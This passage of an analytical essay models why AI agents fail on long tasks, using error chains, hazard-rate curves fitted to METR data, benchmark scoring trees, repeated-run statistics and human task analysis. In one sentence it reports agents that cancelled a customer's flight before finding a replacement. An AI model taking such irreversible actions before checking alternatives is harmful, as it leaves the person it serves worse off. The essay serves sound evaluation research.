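These theories add up costs, whereas tests of agents mostly ask whether the task succeeded. A simple model connects the two. Suppose that at each step an agent on course has a 5% chance of going off course, and an agent off course has a 20% chance of getting back. The task succeeds if the agent is on course at the end. For a long task, the chance of that settles at:

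0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80

It stays there however long the task is. In a chain with the same error rate, success would halve every 14 steps.

Now suppose that one error in fifty is irreversible. The success rate drops to about 80% early on and then halves roughly every 860 steps. This long-run exponential decline depends mainly on the irreversible errors, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to how long a task the agent can manage. The model's weak point is its assumption that the chance of recovery stays at 20%. If a record full of mistakes leads to more mistakes, as in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, recovery would get less likely the longer an agent stays off course.

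### Stable parts

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a related argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) about why complex things so often consist of smaller parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches with 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the assembly he is working on falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch.

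Let p, the chance of an interruption while adding any one part, be 1%. Tempus finishes a watch in only about 43 of every million attempts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.000043. Hora has 111 assemblies to complete (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds 90% of the time. The average number of parts a watchmaker has to add to finish an assembly of n parts, counting the lost work, is:

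(1 / (1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p

That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus. Hora needs 10.6 for each assembly and 1,174 for the watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. (Simon's rough estimate was 4,000, because he counted only about half of Hora's work.)

Every part is as necessary in Hora's watch as in Tempus's, but an interruption destroys less of Hora's work. A programmer gets the same protection by saving a working version before changing anything else.

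The comparison with agents is imperfect, though, because a watchmaker can hardly miss an interruption, but a subassembly with a faulty gear looks finished and goes into the watch. Stable parts protect against errors only if somebody can tell a good part from a bad one. Simon's other example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, shows how much it helps to be able to check each part. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting.

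Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. Some long tasks fit this description, such as writing a set of separate reports, but others, such as debugging a complex system, fit it much less well. The watchmaker's arithmetic doesn't show which kind is more common.

### A few decisions that matter

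Another way for a long task to escape the chain's arithmetic is for most of its steps not to matter much. *Beyond Exponential Decay* makes this argument about text. Of n tokens, k are key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, with an error rate of e_key. The others have a much lower error rate, e_non:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

The paper assumes that e_non approaches zero as the context builds up. The result then depends on how fast the number of key tokens grows. The table shows the chance of success when key tokens have a 5% error rate, the others are always right, and a text of 100 tokens has 10 key ones:

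| Growth in key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 60% | 19% | 0.6% |
| Five more for each tenfold increase | 60% | 46% | 36% |
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first row is LeCun's exponential decay at a slower rate. In the third row, where k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in length multiplies it by 0.77. In the last row, the chance of success does not depend on length.

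The paper hypothesises that k grows more slowly than n, but its evidence supports the first row. It cites measurements in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and treats that share as stable, which means that k grows in proportion to n. The paper also argues that k must level off because one method can compress a context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but a fixed percentage reduction is just as compatible with a fixed percentage of tokens being key.

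The other assumption is also demanding, because e_non has to fall quickly enough to keep the expected number of errors over the whole text below some limit. If it stopped falling at one in 10,000, the ordinary tokens alone would reduce the success rate to 37% after 10,000 tokens. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

The model describes a chain of k links within a longer text and doesn't include repair. Its value for agents is that it raises a question the evidence about tokens doesn't answer: whether an eight-hour task contains eight times as many important decisions as a one-hour task, or only a few more.

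### What benchmark authors write down

Some benchmark authors have had to spell out what a task requires, because they need a program to score it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 research tasks that require long searches on the web, such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has a tree of criteria. The leaves are simple checks that score 0 or 1, and every criterion above them gets its score from its parts. Failing a critical part fails the whole criterion, while failing a non-critical part only loses some of the credit. For a criterion v, the score s(v) is:

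- 0, if any critical part scores less than 1;
- the average score of the non-critical parts, if it has any and all critical parts score 1;
- 1, if all its parts are critical and all score 1.

In the furniture task, the budget is critical but the five items are not, so an answer with four correct items scores 0.8 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it doesn't. Some criteria are also sequential, so failing an early part makes the later ones fail. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, there's no point in checking the address when the paper is wrong.

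The trees have 50 nodes on average, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603 nodes and 357 leaves. The benchmark counts a task as a success only if the final score is exactly 1, and an average can be 1 only if every part scores 1. Every leaf is therefore necessary for full success, and the parts labeled "non-critical" are optional only for partial credit.

All of these requirements concern the answer and its cited sources. The score doesn't depend on which searches the agent ran, their order, or how many unsuitable wardrobes it rejected. A task can therefore require many results while leaving the agent free to choose and repeat the steps.

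*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing the process. It is a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act. Each of its 263 pairs of tasks comes with an execution graph for the version the agent should complete. The nodes are tool calls, and an edge means one call needs another's output. The graphs have 1 to 18 nodes, averaging 3.6 nodes and 2.6 edges.

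Liu and colleagues say that a graph may contain several valid paths, but their statistics on graph size don't include the number of paths. The averages suggest that there are few alternatives. The graphs average 3.6 nodes and 2.6 edges, and a connected graph must have at least one edge fewer than it has nodes. If most of the graphs are connected, most must therefore be chains or trees, with only one route between any two calls. However, a language model wrote each graph as a working solution, so a task may have alternatives that its graph doesn't show.

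The scoring again requires less than the graph contains. It checks for critical actions, the calls that make the requested change, such as sending an email. Tasks that require a change have 1.2 of these on average. The order of the calls doesn't affect the score, and neither do extra or repeated calls.

One group of 34 pairs tests what an agent does when an indispensable tool fails. To build these, Liu and colleagues had to make sure that an agent could not reach the critical action without the tool. A tool for forwarding emails, for instance, isn't necessary even though the most obvious plan uses it, because an agent can usually read the message and send its contents in a new email.

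### How much the chain view can concede

The chain view can still hold when tasks allow branching and repair. Suppose a task has m stages, each with a necessary result, and the agent achieves each result with probability s after using every available alternative and retry. If the results are independent, the task succeeds with probability s^m. Branching and repair within a stage raise s, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with m. For example, if one retry raises s from 95% to 99.75%, the task's chance of success halves every 277 stages instead of every 14. If the agent can't achieve one of the necessary results, the task fails however many alternatives it has at other stages.

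An agent that gets each leaf right 98% of the time would get everything right on an average *Mind2Web 2* tree, which has 34 leaves, half the time, and on the largest tree less than 0.1% of the time. Landmarks can also divide a task into stages. Hoffmann and colleagues had planning software work towards a few landmarks at a time instead of the final goal. Two versions of one planner became faster on all eight kinds of task tested, and another planner on about half of them, though the plans were usually slightly longer. When described coarsely enough, many tasks do look like a series of necessary stages.

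The reply shows that an agent with alternatives can still face a long list of requirements, but it assumes that each stage is over once the agent moves on. A landmark has to be true at some point in every plan. The definition doesn't limit how many times the agent may try, or require it to succeed before starting on something else. An agent that has chosen five pieces of furniture can still go over the list, find that the wardrobe puts the total over budget, and replace it. One such review can catch mistakes from any earlier stage, so the chance of success need not be the product of separate chances fixed at each stage.

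Whether a necessary step fits the chain model therefore depends on what happens after it fails. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a customer's flight before looking for another, then found none that was suitable. If they had looked first, the customer could have kept the original flight. An irreversible action like this fits the chain model well, and so does a mistake that nobody notices before the work is handed in. The number of necessary steps in a task doesn't show how many of them fit the model in these ways. Even when a task allows repair, an agent may not attempt it, so records of actual runs are needed to see whether agents do.

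## The case that longer tasks are harder, and what success curves can decide

Agents may fail on long tasks because those tasks are harder, not only because there is more to do. A job that takes a skilled person eight hours often contains something difficult, such as finding out why a program gives wrong answers only when two people use it at once. An agent that can't do that part will fail however carefully it does the rest.

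In this view, the hardest step determines the chance of success. Suppose a task has 30 steps, and the agent always gets 29 right but gets the other right only 40% of the time. It will complete the task 40% of the time, and adding a hundred easy steps would not change that. In Sourbut's model, failures also come from missing abilities, but longer tasks draw more requirements from the same pool, whereas in this view the requirements get harder as tasks get longer.

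There are good reasons to expect longer tasks in test suites to be harder. People often spend a long time on a task because they have to work something out. METR's rule against easily split work excludes most tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. METR also mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, so a long task is likely to be in the suite because it contains something hard.

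How long a task takes a person also depends on what they already know. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and regular maintainers took to fix the same problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. Much of that difference probably came from knowing the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. A defender of the chain view could reply that the contractors had more steps to do, because they had to read code that the maintainers already knew.

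Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of equal length.

### Wide problems and deep problems

We can think of solving a problem as searching a tree, where each branch is a possible next step. A problem is wide if each point has many branches, and deep if the solution is many steps away. Finding the one idea that makes a proof work is a wide problem. Copying 5,000 entries from one ledger to another is a deep problem, even though each entry is easy to copy.

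Skill helps more with a problem's width than with its depth. White has 20 possible first moves in chess, but a strong player seriously considers only a few. A solver who ignores nearly all the bad branches can choose somewhat randomly among the rest and still do well. Depth is harder to overcome, because each move is another chance to make a mistake. If some mistakes are irreversible, even a very able solver will fail on a long enough problem.

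METR's longer tasks involve more steps, and the steps are also harder. Picking out the shell script from four files takes one easy choice. Making the trading program 30 times faster takes many more steps and requires specialised code for graphics processors. A curve that plots success against human time therefore reflects both the ability to find a good approach and the ability to carry it out consistently.

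A problem's depth and the skill it requires are not completely separate. An expert may do in one familiar move what takes a beginner ten, so skill can make a problem shallower. Checking the work also reduces the risk that comes with depth. Still, the distinction matters because an agent that makes mistakes on easy steps needs different improvements from one that can't find the right approach.

Length can cause failure even when every step is easy. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models only had to look up numbers and add them, but they still lost track within a few turns. However, agents don't always do much worse on longer tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, sorted into four bands by estimated human time. On software tasks, the average share of the work that agents completed fell from 0.90 in the shortest band (up to 5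 minutes) to 0.44 in the longest (2 hours or more). On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These scores give partial credit, so they are a weaker measure of how often agents finished whole tasks. They suggest that performance depends more on what a longer task adds than on the extra time.

Most comparisons of short and long tasks can't separate the two causes. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of interactive assistants, measured the length of 120 tasks from six families by the best available solution to each, so an agent's aimless repetition didn't add to the length. Eight models succeeded less often on the tasks with longer solutions, but the paper notes that those tasks may also have needed more searching or had stricter safety rules.

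### A hazard rate that falls

Ord's 2025 model assumed a constant hazard rate. Hamilton (2026) tested that assumption by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data, which lets the hazard rate change:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^κ)

As before, t is the time a human takes and S(t) is the agent's chance of success. The scale parameter λ sets the overall level of risk, and the shape parameter κ sets how the risk changes with task length. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises with length, as it does for machine parts that wear out. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls. At κ = 0.6, for example, it drops by about 24% each time the length doubles.

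The table shows what this means for three agents with the same 50% time horizon:

| Length of task | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low κ is therefore a mixed blessing. It means more success on very long tasks and more failure on short ones.

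Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model and for people. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The four-to-sixfold gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons is consistent with this, since it corresponds to a κ of about 0.8 to 0.6. More capable models had a much lower overall risk, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton interprets the difference between people and models to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas models keep making random errors throughout.

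The Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's logistic curve, which also has two adjustable numbers. It did better for seven models and worse for seven, and a joint analysis of all fourteen slightly favoured the logistic curve. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) used a stricter test, fitting each curve to all but one family of similar tasks and then predicting the results for that family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, though the Weibull curve and several others did about as well.

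A logistic curve describes how success depends on difficulty, without assuming that risk accumulates during a run. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, which models risk accumulating over time. Since the two fit about equally well, the data don't favor either account of failure. The data are also thin in places, with only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

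Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. The Weibull curve was bound to fit at least as well as his exponential curve, which is a special case of it, but he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He concluded that agents do better than his earlier model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

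Claude Opus 4.5's results puzzled Ord. It had an impressive 50% horizon but only an ordinary 80% horizon, so he expected it to have a low, human-like κ. Instead, its κ was like that of other agents, and its λ was like that of people. Ord thought noise might be the reason, and METR's note shows how sensitive such curves can be. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results on short tasks made the whole curve steeper.

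The choice of curve matters most when estimating horizons at very high success rates. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and nobody can tell from the data which is right. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains.

### Why a falling hazard rate doesn't prove repair

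It is tempting to conclude that agents, and people even more so, get safer as they go because they correct their mistakes. But a mixture of risky and safe tasks can also make the average hazard rate fall, just as a mixture of weaker and stronger people can. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are risky, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are safe, with a half-life of 8 hours. Each task is a pure chain with a constant hazard rate. The average success rate at length t, in hours, is:

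S(t) = ½ × 0.5^(t/0.5) + ½ × 0.5^(t/8)

At one hour, the risky tasks succeed 25% of the time and the safe ones 92%, for an average of 58%. At eight hours, the risky ones almost never succeed and the safe ones succeed half the time, for an average of 25%. Extrapolating from the one-hour average alone with a constant hazard rate would predict about 1% at eight hours.

| Length of task | Average of both kinds | Constant hazard rate, fitted at one hour |
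|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 73% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 1% |

A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour results would have a κ of about 0.45. That is between Hamilton's figures for people and for leading models, although no agent in the example ever fixes a mistake.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* derives a similar effect for repeated attempts. If every problem has a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt, only about 0.1% of the problems will remain unsolved after ten attempts. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 9% will remain unsolved. Each problem's failure rate still falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average falls far more slowly because the problems that remain unsolved are mostly the hardest ones.

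Errors in the measured lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the true length of a task, and that researchers' estimates are even less accurate. Long tasks mistaken for short ones lower agents' success rate at the short end of the curve, and short tasks mistaken for long ones raise it at the long end.

A risk of failure that doesn't depend on task length would have a similar effect. An agent that misreads the instructions in a few percent of runs will fail some one-minute tasks that it could easily do, and METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. This may also explain part of the human result. METR says that the people it timed often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and such failures would lower κ too.

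The curve isn't good evidence that people are better than agents at repairing mistakes, though they may be. A constant hazard rate wouldn't show that repair was absent either, since irreversible errors alone could produce one.

### How much difficulty varies at the same length

The mixture example assumes that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in risk. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty relates to length in their study of October 2026, using a method that examiners use to score students and questions together. Each AI gets one number for ability and each task gets one for difficulty:

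log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − β × difficulty

One model splits a task's difficulty into three parts: one that depends on how long the task takes a human, one shared with similar tasks, and one specific to the task. The first part follows a flexible curve that can rise or stay level as human time increases, but can't fall. On tasks left out of the fitting, this model predicted success better than a straight line did on all 12 measures.

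Difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This flat stretch fits the idea that longer tasks are harder only when the added length includes something harder. Both this idea and the chain view can explain the steady rise in difficulty above 30 minutes.

Nobody has settled how widely difficulty varies at a given length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a similar model and found a very wide spread. He estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute on tasks chosen at random, because very hard tasks lowered the average success rate. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that Moss had probably overestimated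 the spread by treating rough estimates of human time as exact. Barry's own model put the 80% horizons of recent leading models at about twice METR's figures.

### Running the same task again

Running an agent on the same task many times can show whether it fails because it lacks a necessary ability, in which case it fails every time, or because it makes random slips, in which case it sometimes succeeds. The comparison works best between tasks of similar length, because random slips would also make agents succeed almost every time on very short tasks and fail almost every time on very long ones.

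*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability (2026)* separates the two sources of variation. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a particular task, and let μ be the average of p over all tasks. Then:

μ(1 − μ) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total variation in outcomes. On the right, the first term is the variation from chance within tasks, and the second is the variation from differences between tasks. The first term is zero if every outcome is fixed in advance, because p is then always 0 or 1, and the second is zero if every task has the same chance of success.

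METR's data contain strong signs of fixed differences. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by AI and task, and found that in 83% of the groups, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if an AI's chance of success depended only on the length of the task and its runs were independent.

METR's note also gives success rates for individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time on all but six of the 34 public tasks. It failed every time on three of these and succeeded on between a quarter and half of its runs on the other three. One of the tasks it always failed takes a person about eight hours. Opus 4.6 succeeded on that task every time and did much better than Opus 4.5 on three similar ones. All four are optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. This improvement looks more like a new ability than a slightly lower rate of slips.

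*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports repeated runs on quite different tasks, with several agents each attempting 500 real software problems ten times. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, it would solve 0.5% of them in all five of five runs and 88% in at least one. If it always solved or always failed each problem, both figures would be 34.4%. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, well away from both extremes.

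*cua-speedrun (2026)* gives results for GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks, and *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version) (2026)* gives results for a small coding agent. *ORAgentBench (2026)* covers planning and optimisation problems, and *Bank-World (2026)* covers banking work. *MultiVerse (2026)* averages results over many models and the software that runs them.

| Agent and source | Runs per task | Always succeeded | Mixed | Always failed |
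|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, *cua-speedrun* | 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Devstral-2, Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| Small coding agent, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *ORAgentBench* | 3 | 13% | 31% | 56% |
| Average of many models, *MultiVerse* | 3 | 33% | 33% | 34% |
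| Opus, *Bank-World* | 8 | 24% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini, *Bank-World* | 8 | 0% | 76% | 24% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because more runs give an agent more chances to produce a mixed result. Even so, the share of variation due to chance within tasks ranges widely, from about 7% for GPT-6 Astra to 34% for the small coding agent and about 44% in *MultiVerse*. In the banking tests, however, mixed results were the largest group for all four models.

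Random slips seem to be common in flying too. *AeroCopilotBench (2026)* tested 12 models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, three times per task, and 31% of the combinations of model and task had mixed results. For ten of the models, more than half of the required steps they left out in failed runs were steps they carried out in another run of the same task, so they could usually do these steps but didn't do them reliably.

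Small differences early in a run can determine whether it succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the same model had to change part of Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

In *ORAgentBench*, the share of problems that the agent solved in some runs but not others hardly changed with difficulty, going from 34% in the easy group to 29% in the hard group. The share it solved every time fell from 22% to 3%, while the share it never solved rose from 44% to 68%. This suggests that harder problems mainly add obstacles the agent can't get past, although the results come from one agent with three runs per problem.

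Khanal and colleagues found that, for the strongest models in their study, success rates varied at least 2.37 times as much between long tasks as between short ones. Chance alone could produce this difference, so it may not be further evidence about length. Suppose every short task has a 95% chance of success and every long task has a 50% chance. With three runs per task, measured success rates would vary about five times as much between long tasks as between short ones, even though all the long tasks were equally hard.

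### What repeated runs leave open

A task that an agent never completes isn't necessarily too hard for it. The task may be broken, or the scoring may reject good answers, and either could be true of some of the six tasks that GPT-6 Astra always failed. A long series of slips can also make success so unlikely that all eight runs fail.

Mixed results are ambiguous as well. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time may face one difficult step that it gets right 40% of the time, or 18 easier steps, each of which it gets right 95% of the time. Its record of successes and failures would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires checking whether the failed runs first go wrong at the same step.

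Fixed outcomes also can't separate the view that longer tasks are harder from Sourbut's version of the chain. The two differ on whether each requirement is more likely to be beyond the agent's ability in a longer task. Suppose a one-hour task has ten requirements and an eight-hour task has 80. If each requirement has a 2% chance of being beyond the agent in both tasks, the longer task fails more often only because it has more requirements. If that chance rises from 2% in the shorter task to 10% in the longer one, the requirements are getting harder too. Researchers could measure this by listing the requirements and testing the agent on each one separately.

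## Order, choice and overlap in practised human work

Safety engineers and training departments have been listing what jobs require for decades. Many of these jobs are routine, such as working at a supermarket till, editing a manuscript or connecting a telephone call, and the people who do them know the steps in advance. If any long tasks consist of necessary steps in a fixed order, these should.

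### Goals and plans

Hierarchical task analysis, which John Annett and Keith Duncan introduced in 1967, is a common way to list the parts of a job. They developed it to train people to run steelworks and petrochemical plants, and it had been in continuous use for over 30 years when Stanton reviewed it in *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006).

Older methods of task analysis recorded a worker's movements, which is enough when the job is the same every time. In more complex jobs, as Annett explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003), people reach the same goal by different routes depending on the circumstances, so a list of actions can mislead. His method divides the goal of the job into subgoals, then divides those again.

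The basic unit of the analysis is an operation, which has a goal, a situation that calls for it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the goal has been reached. Someone hammering a nail checks whether it is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, and checks again. The description doesn't specify the number of blows, and a weak blow only leads to another one, so even the smallest unit includes some repair. Annett warns that analysts often ignore feedback, perhaps because they assume that simple actions always work, and that operators who haven't learned to interpret feedback can make serious errors.

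An analyst could go on dividing a task forever, so Annett and Duncan proposed a rule for when to stop. The analyst estimates p, the chance that an operation fails, and c, the loss if it does, and stops when p × c is acceptably low. Suppose an agent misreads a file 2% of the time and loses a minute each time. The expected loss is 1.2 seconds, so "read the file" doesn't need to be divided further. If the agent also has a 2% chance of installing a patch wrongly on a live system, and each mistake takes five hours to fix, the expected loss is six minutes, so the analyst should probably examine the installation more closely.

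This is a practical way to decide how finely to divide a task, but its steps vary greatly in size because the risky parts get more attention than the safe ones. The right amount of detail also depends on the worker. A training course for complete beginners needs far more detail than a study of experienced staff.

The part of the method that matters most here is the plan, the rule that says when to do each subgoal. A list of subgoals has numbers, but the numbers only help readers find their way around, and the order of the work is in the plan. Annett illustrates this with an analysis of a supermarket checkout from a 2001 book by Andrew Shepherd, and with a team hunting submarines from the operations room of a warship. Most of the examples in this table come from those two analyses:

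| Kind of plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | Choose an item, work out how to price it, then enter the price |
| Conditional | Clean the conveyor belt if something spills |
| Choice | Take cash, a charge card, a credit card or a cheque |
| Optional | Get help with packing if the customer wants it |
| Repeated | Price items until there are none left |
| Simultaneous | Keep scanning for submarines while classifying the contacts already found |
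| Any order | Clean the rooms of a house |

Annett says a fixed order is the most common kind of plan, which is some support for the chain view, though he gives no count. But all six plans in his own example, the checkout analysis, include a condition, a choice or a loop. If a barcode doesn't scan, the cashier can enter the price another way. If the bank refuses a card, the cashier goes back to asking how the customer wants to pay. In HPOG's *What is Task Analysis*, a fact sheet for the oil and gas industry, the example plan for clearing a blockage also has a loop, which repeats the steps if the blockage is still there.

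These analyses depend on what people know about their own work. Annett once met skilled operators who couldn't say what cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked one source of information after another showed that the operator was unconsciously listening to the machinery, not watching the product. The analyses also describe how people do a job, or how they should do it, so they don't prove that a step is necessary.

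### The login bug as a plan

Hu Wei's ten-step bug fix translates easily into this form. The ten original steps are the ones at the lowest level:

| Goal | Plan |
|---|---|
| 0. Fix the login bug and update the documentation | Do 1. Then do 2 and 3, in either order or at the same time. Then do 4. |
| 1. Find the cause | Do 1.1 and 1.2, in either order or at the same time. Then do 1.3. |
| 1.1. Examine the login file | Search for it (1.1.1), then read it (1.1.2). |
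| 1.2. Examine the helper file | Search for it (1.2.1), then read it (1.2.2). |
| 1.3. Work out the cause | |
| 2. Repair the code | Do 2.1 or 2.2, then 2.3. If the tests fail, undo the patch and try the other one. If both fail, go back to 1. |
| 2.1. Apply patch A | |
| 2.2. Apply patch B | |
| 2.3. Run the tests | |
| 3. Update the documentation | |
| 4. Write the report | |

At the top level, this task is nearly a chain of steps: find the cause, repair the code, write the report. The choices and loops occur within those steps.

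Writing the plan also means deciding what to do when something goes wrong. Hu Wei's list has no rule for what to do if neither patch works. Under the plan, the agent goes back to look for the cause again, so it can recover from a wrong diagnosis as long as the tests expose it. But if the agent updated the documentation while it was still testing patches, it may have described the wrong cause and will then have to rewrite the documentation.

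### Choosing between methods

Card, Moran and Newell (1983), in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, used a similar hierarchy to predict how long skilled people take to do tasks on a computer. They called their models GOMS, after the models' four parts. Goals are what the person wants to achieve, such as correcting a word. Operators are basic actions, such as pressing a key or looking at the page. Methods are familiar sequences of operators and subgoals that achieve a goal. Selection rules determine which method the person will use when there are several.

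The simplest version is the keystroke-level model. As Kieras (1993) puts it in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, you list the actions and add up their times. Olson and Olson (1990), in *The Growth of Cognitive Modeling in Human-Computer Interaction Since GOMS*, give these standard values:

- K, pressing a key: 0.28 seconds for an average typist
- P, pointing with a mouse: 1.1 seconds
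- H, moving a hand between keyboard and mouse: 0.4 seconds
- M, preparing mentally for the next few actions: 1.35 seconds

Card and colleagues applied the model to someone who is typing and notices a misspelled word n words back. One method is to leave typing mode, select the word, replace it, and return to where the typing stopped. This takes four mental preparations, two mouse movements, four hand movements and an average of 10.5 keystrokes (an average word has 4.5 letters):

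4M + 2P + 4H + 10.5K = 5.4 + 2.2 + 1.6 + 2.9 = 12.1 seconds

The other method is to delete everything back to the mistake, one word at a time, and type it again. Each word costs one keystroke to delete and 5.5 to retype, and the typist pauses to think once for every four deletions. Getting started takes one more keystroke and one more pause:

(1 + n/4)M + (1 + 6.5n)K = 1.6 + 2.16n seconds

Deleting takes about 6 seconds when the mistake is two words back, and is clearly faster than replacing. If the mistake is ten words back, deleting takes about 23 seconds and replacing is faster. The two methods take equally long when the mistake is 4.9 words back.

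The two methods share few actions. The task requires only the corrected word, so an expert can use either method, but the choice is predictable because experts usually take the faster one. In tests with a text editor, the selection rules predicted which method people used about 90% of the time on the data used to write the rules, and about 80% on new data.

Like the login bug, text editing looks more like a fixed sequence when described in broad stages than in single actions. Card and colleagues described the same editing session with nine models, ranging from one operator per edit to single keystrokes and glances. The coarser models got 80% to 100% of the operators in the right sequence, but at the level of keystrokes that fell to about 50%. People looked back at the manuscript at unpredictable moments, and one typist licked her fingers before turning the page, usually one edit too early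 as well. The time predictions were about equally accurate at nearly every level, because an extra or mistimed glance hardly changes the total.

Practice can remove steps that an outsider wouldn't see. One user made the same complicated edit 1,100 times with the same method. She paused to think 13 times among the keystrokes on her seventh attempt and seven times on attempt 527, when the pauses took about a third of the time the model allowed for thinking. Her physical actions were the same both times, so a keystroke log would show the same number of steps.

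### What experts do about their mistakes

The main limit of GOMS is that it describes skilled people who make no errors. Olson and Olson list this among its shortcomings, and also note that it doesn't cover learning or fatigue and assumes people do one thing at a time. Card and colleagues acknowledged the point about errors and measured how much the models left out.

In a recorded session, an expert typist made 70 edits to a manuscript in about 20 minutes. She made errors in 25 of the edits, which took an average of 24.5 seconds instead of the 12.5 they would have taken without the errors. Making, noticing and undoing errors took up 26% of her time.

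If the first error had ended the attempt, as it would in a chain, she would almost certainly have failed. A person with a 64% chance of getting each edit right the first time, and independent errors, would get through all 70 about once in 27 trillion attempts. She kept going because nearly all her errors were small. A typing mistake added about 1.5 seconds and a command that did the wrong thing added about 4 seconds, and she had a routine way of fixing each. In this kind of work, the chance of finishing depends very little on the number of errors.

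Three other errors took 43, 52 and 121 seconds and accounted for 72% of all the time she lost. In the longest, she changed the wrong line and then couldn't find the right one in a large file. She had no routine for this and had to work out what to do. Even in an expert's routine work, most of the time lost to errors came from a few moments when she had no routine to follow. The exact figures come from one typist and may not generalise, and measuring lost time misses any errors she never noticed.

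Other studies of text editing suggest that she wasn't unusual. Embley and Nagy, in *Behavioral Aspects of Text Editors*, put unpredictable activity at 25% to 50% of the time people spend on a task in realistic conditions. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues (1982) recorded secretaries and other office workers doing their normal jobs and found that about one keystroke in eight was a deletion. Some of these deletions must have been changes of mind rather than corrections of typing errors, but a model of error-free typing would leave out both.

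A test of the keystroke-level model shows how easily such departures can be left out of the results. Card and colleagues observed 1,280 attempts by 28 expert users at 14 tasks on 10 computer programs, after telling the users which method to use and letting them practise it. The model's predictions were typically within about 21% of the actual times, but this figure covers only the 855 attempts the researchers analysed. They excluded the other third because the user had made a significant error or used a different method. The model therefore predicts the time for a fixed sequence well when people follow it, but it doesn't measure how often they do. In this test, even experts who had just practised the sequence often didn't follow it.

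### Doing several things at once

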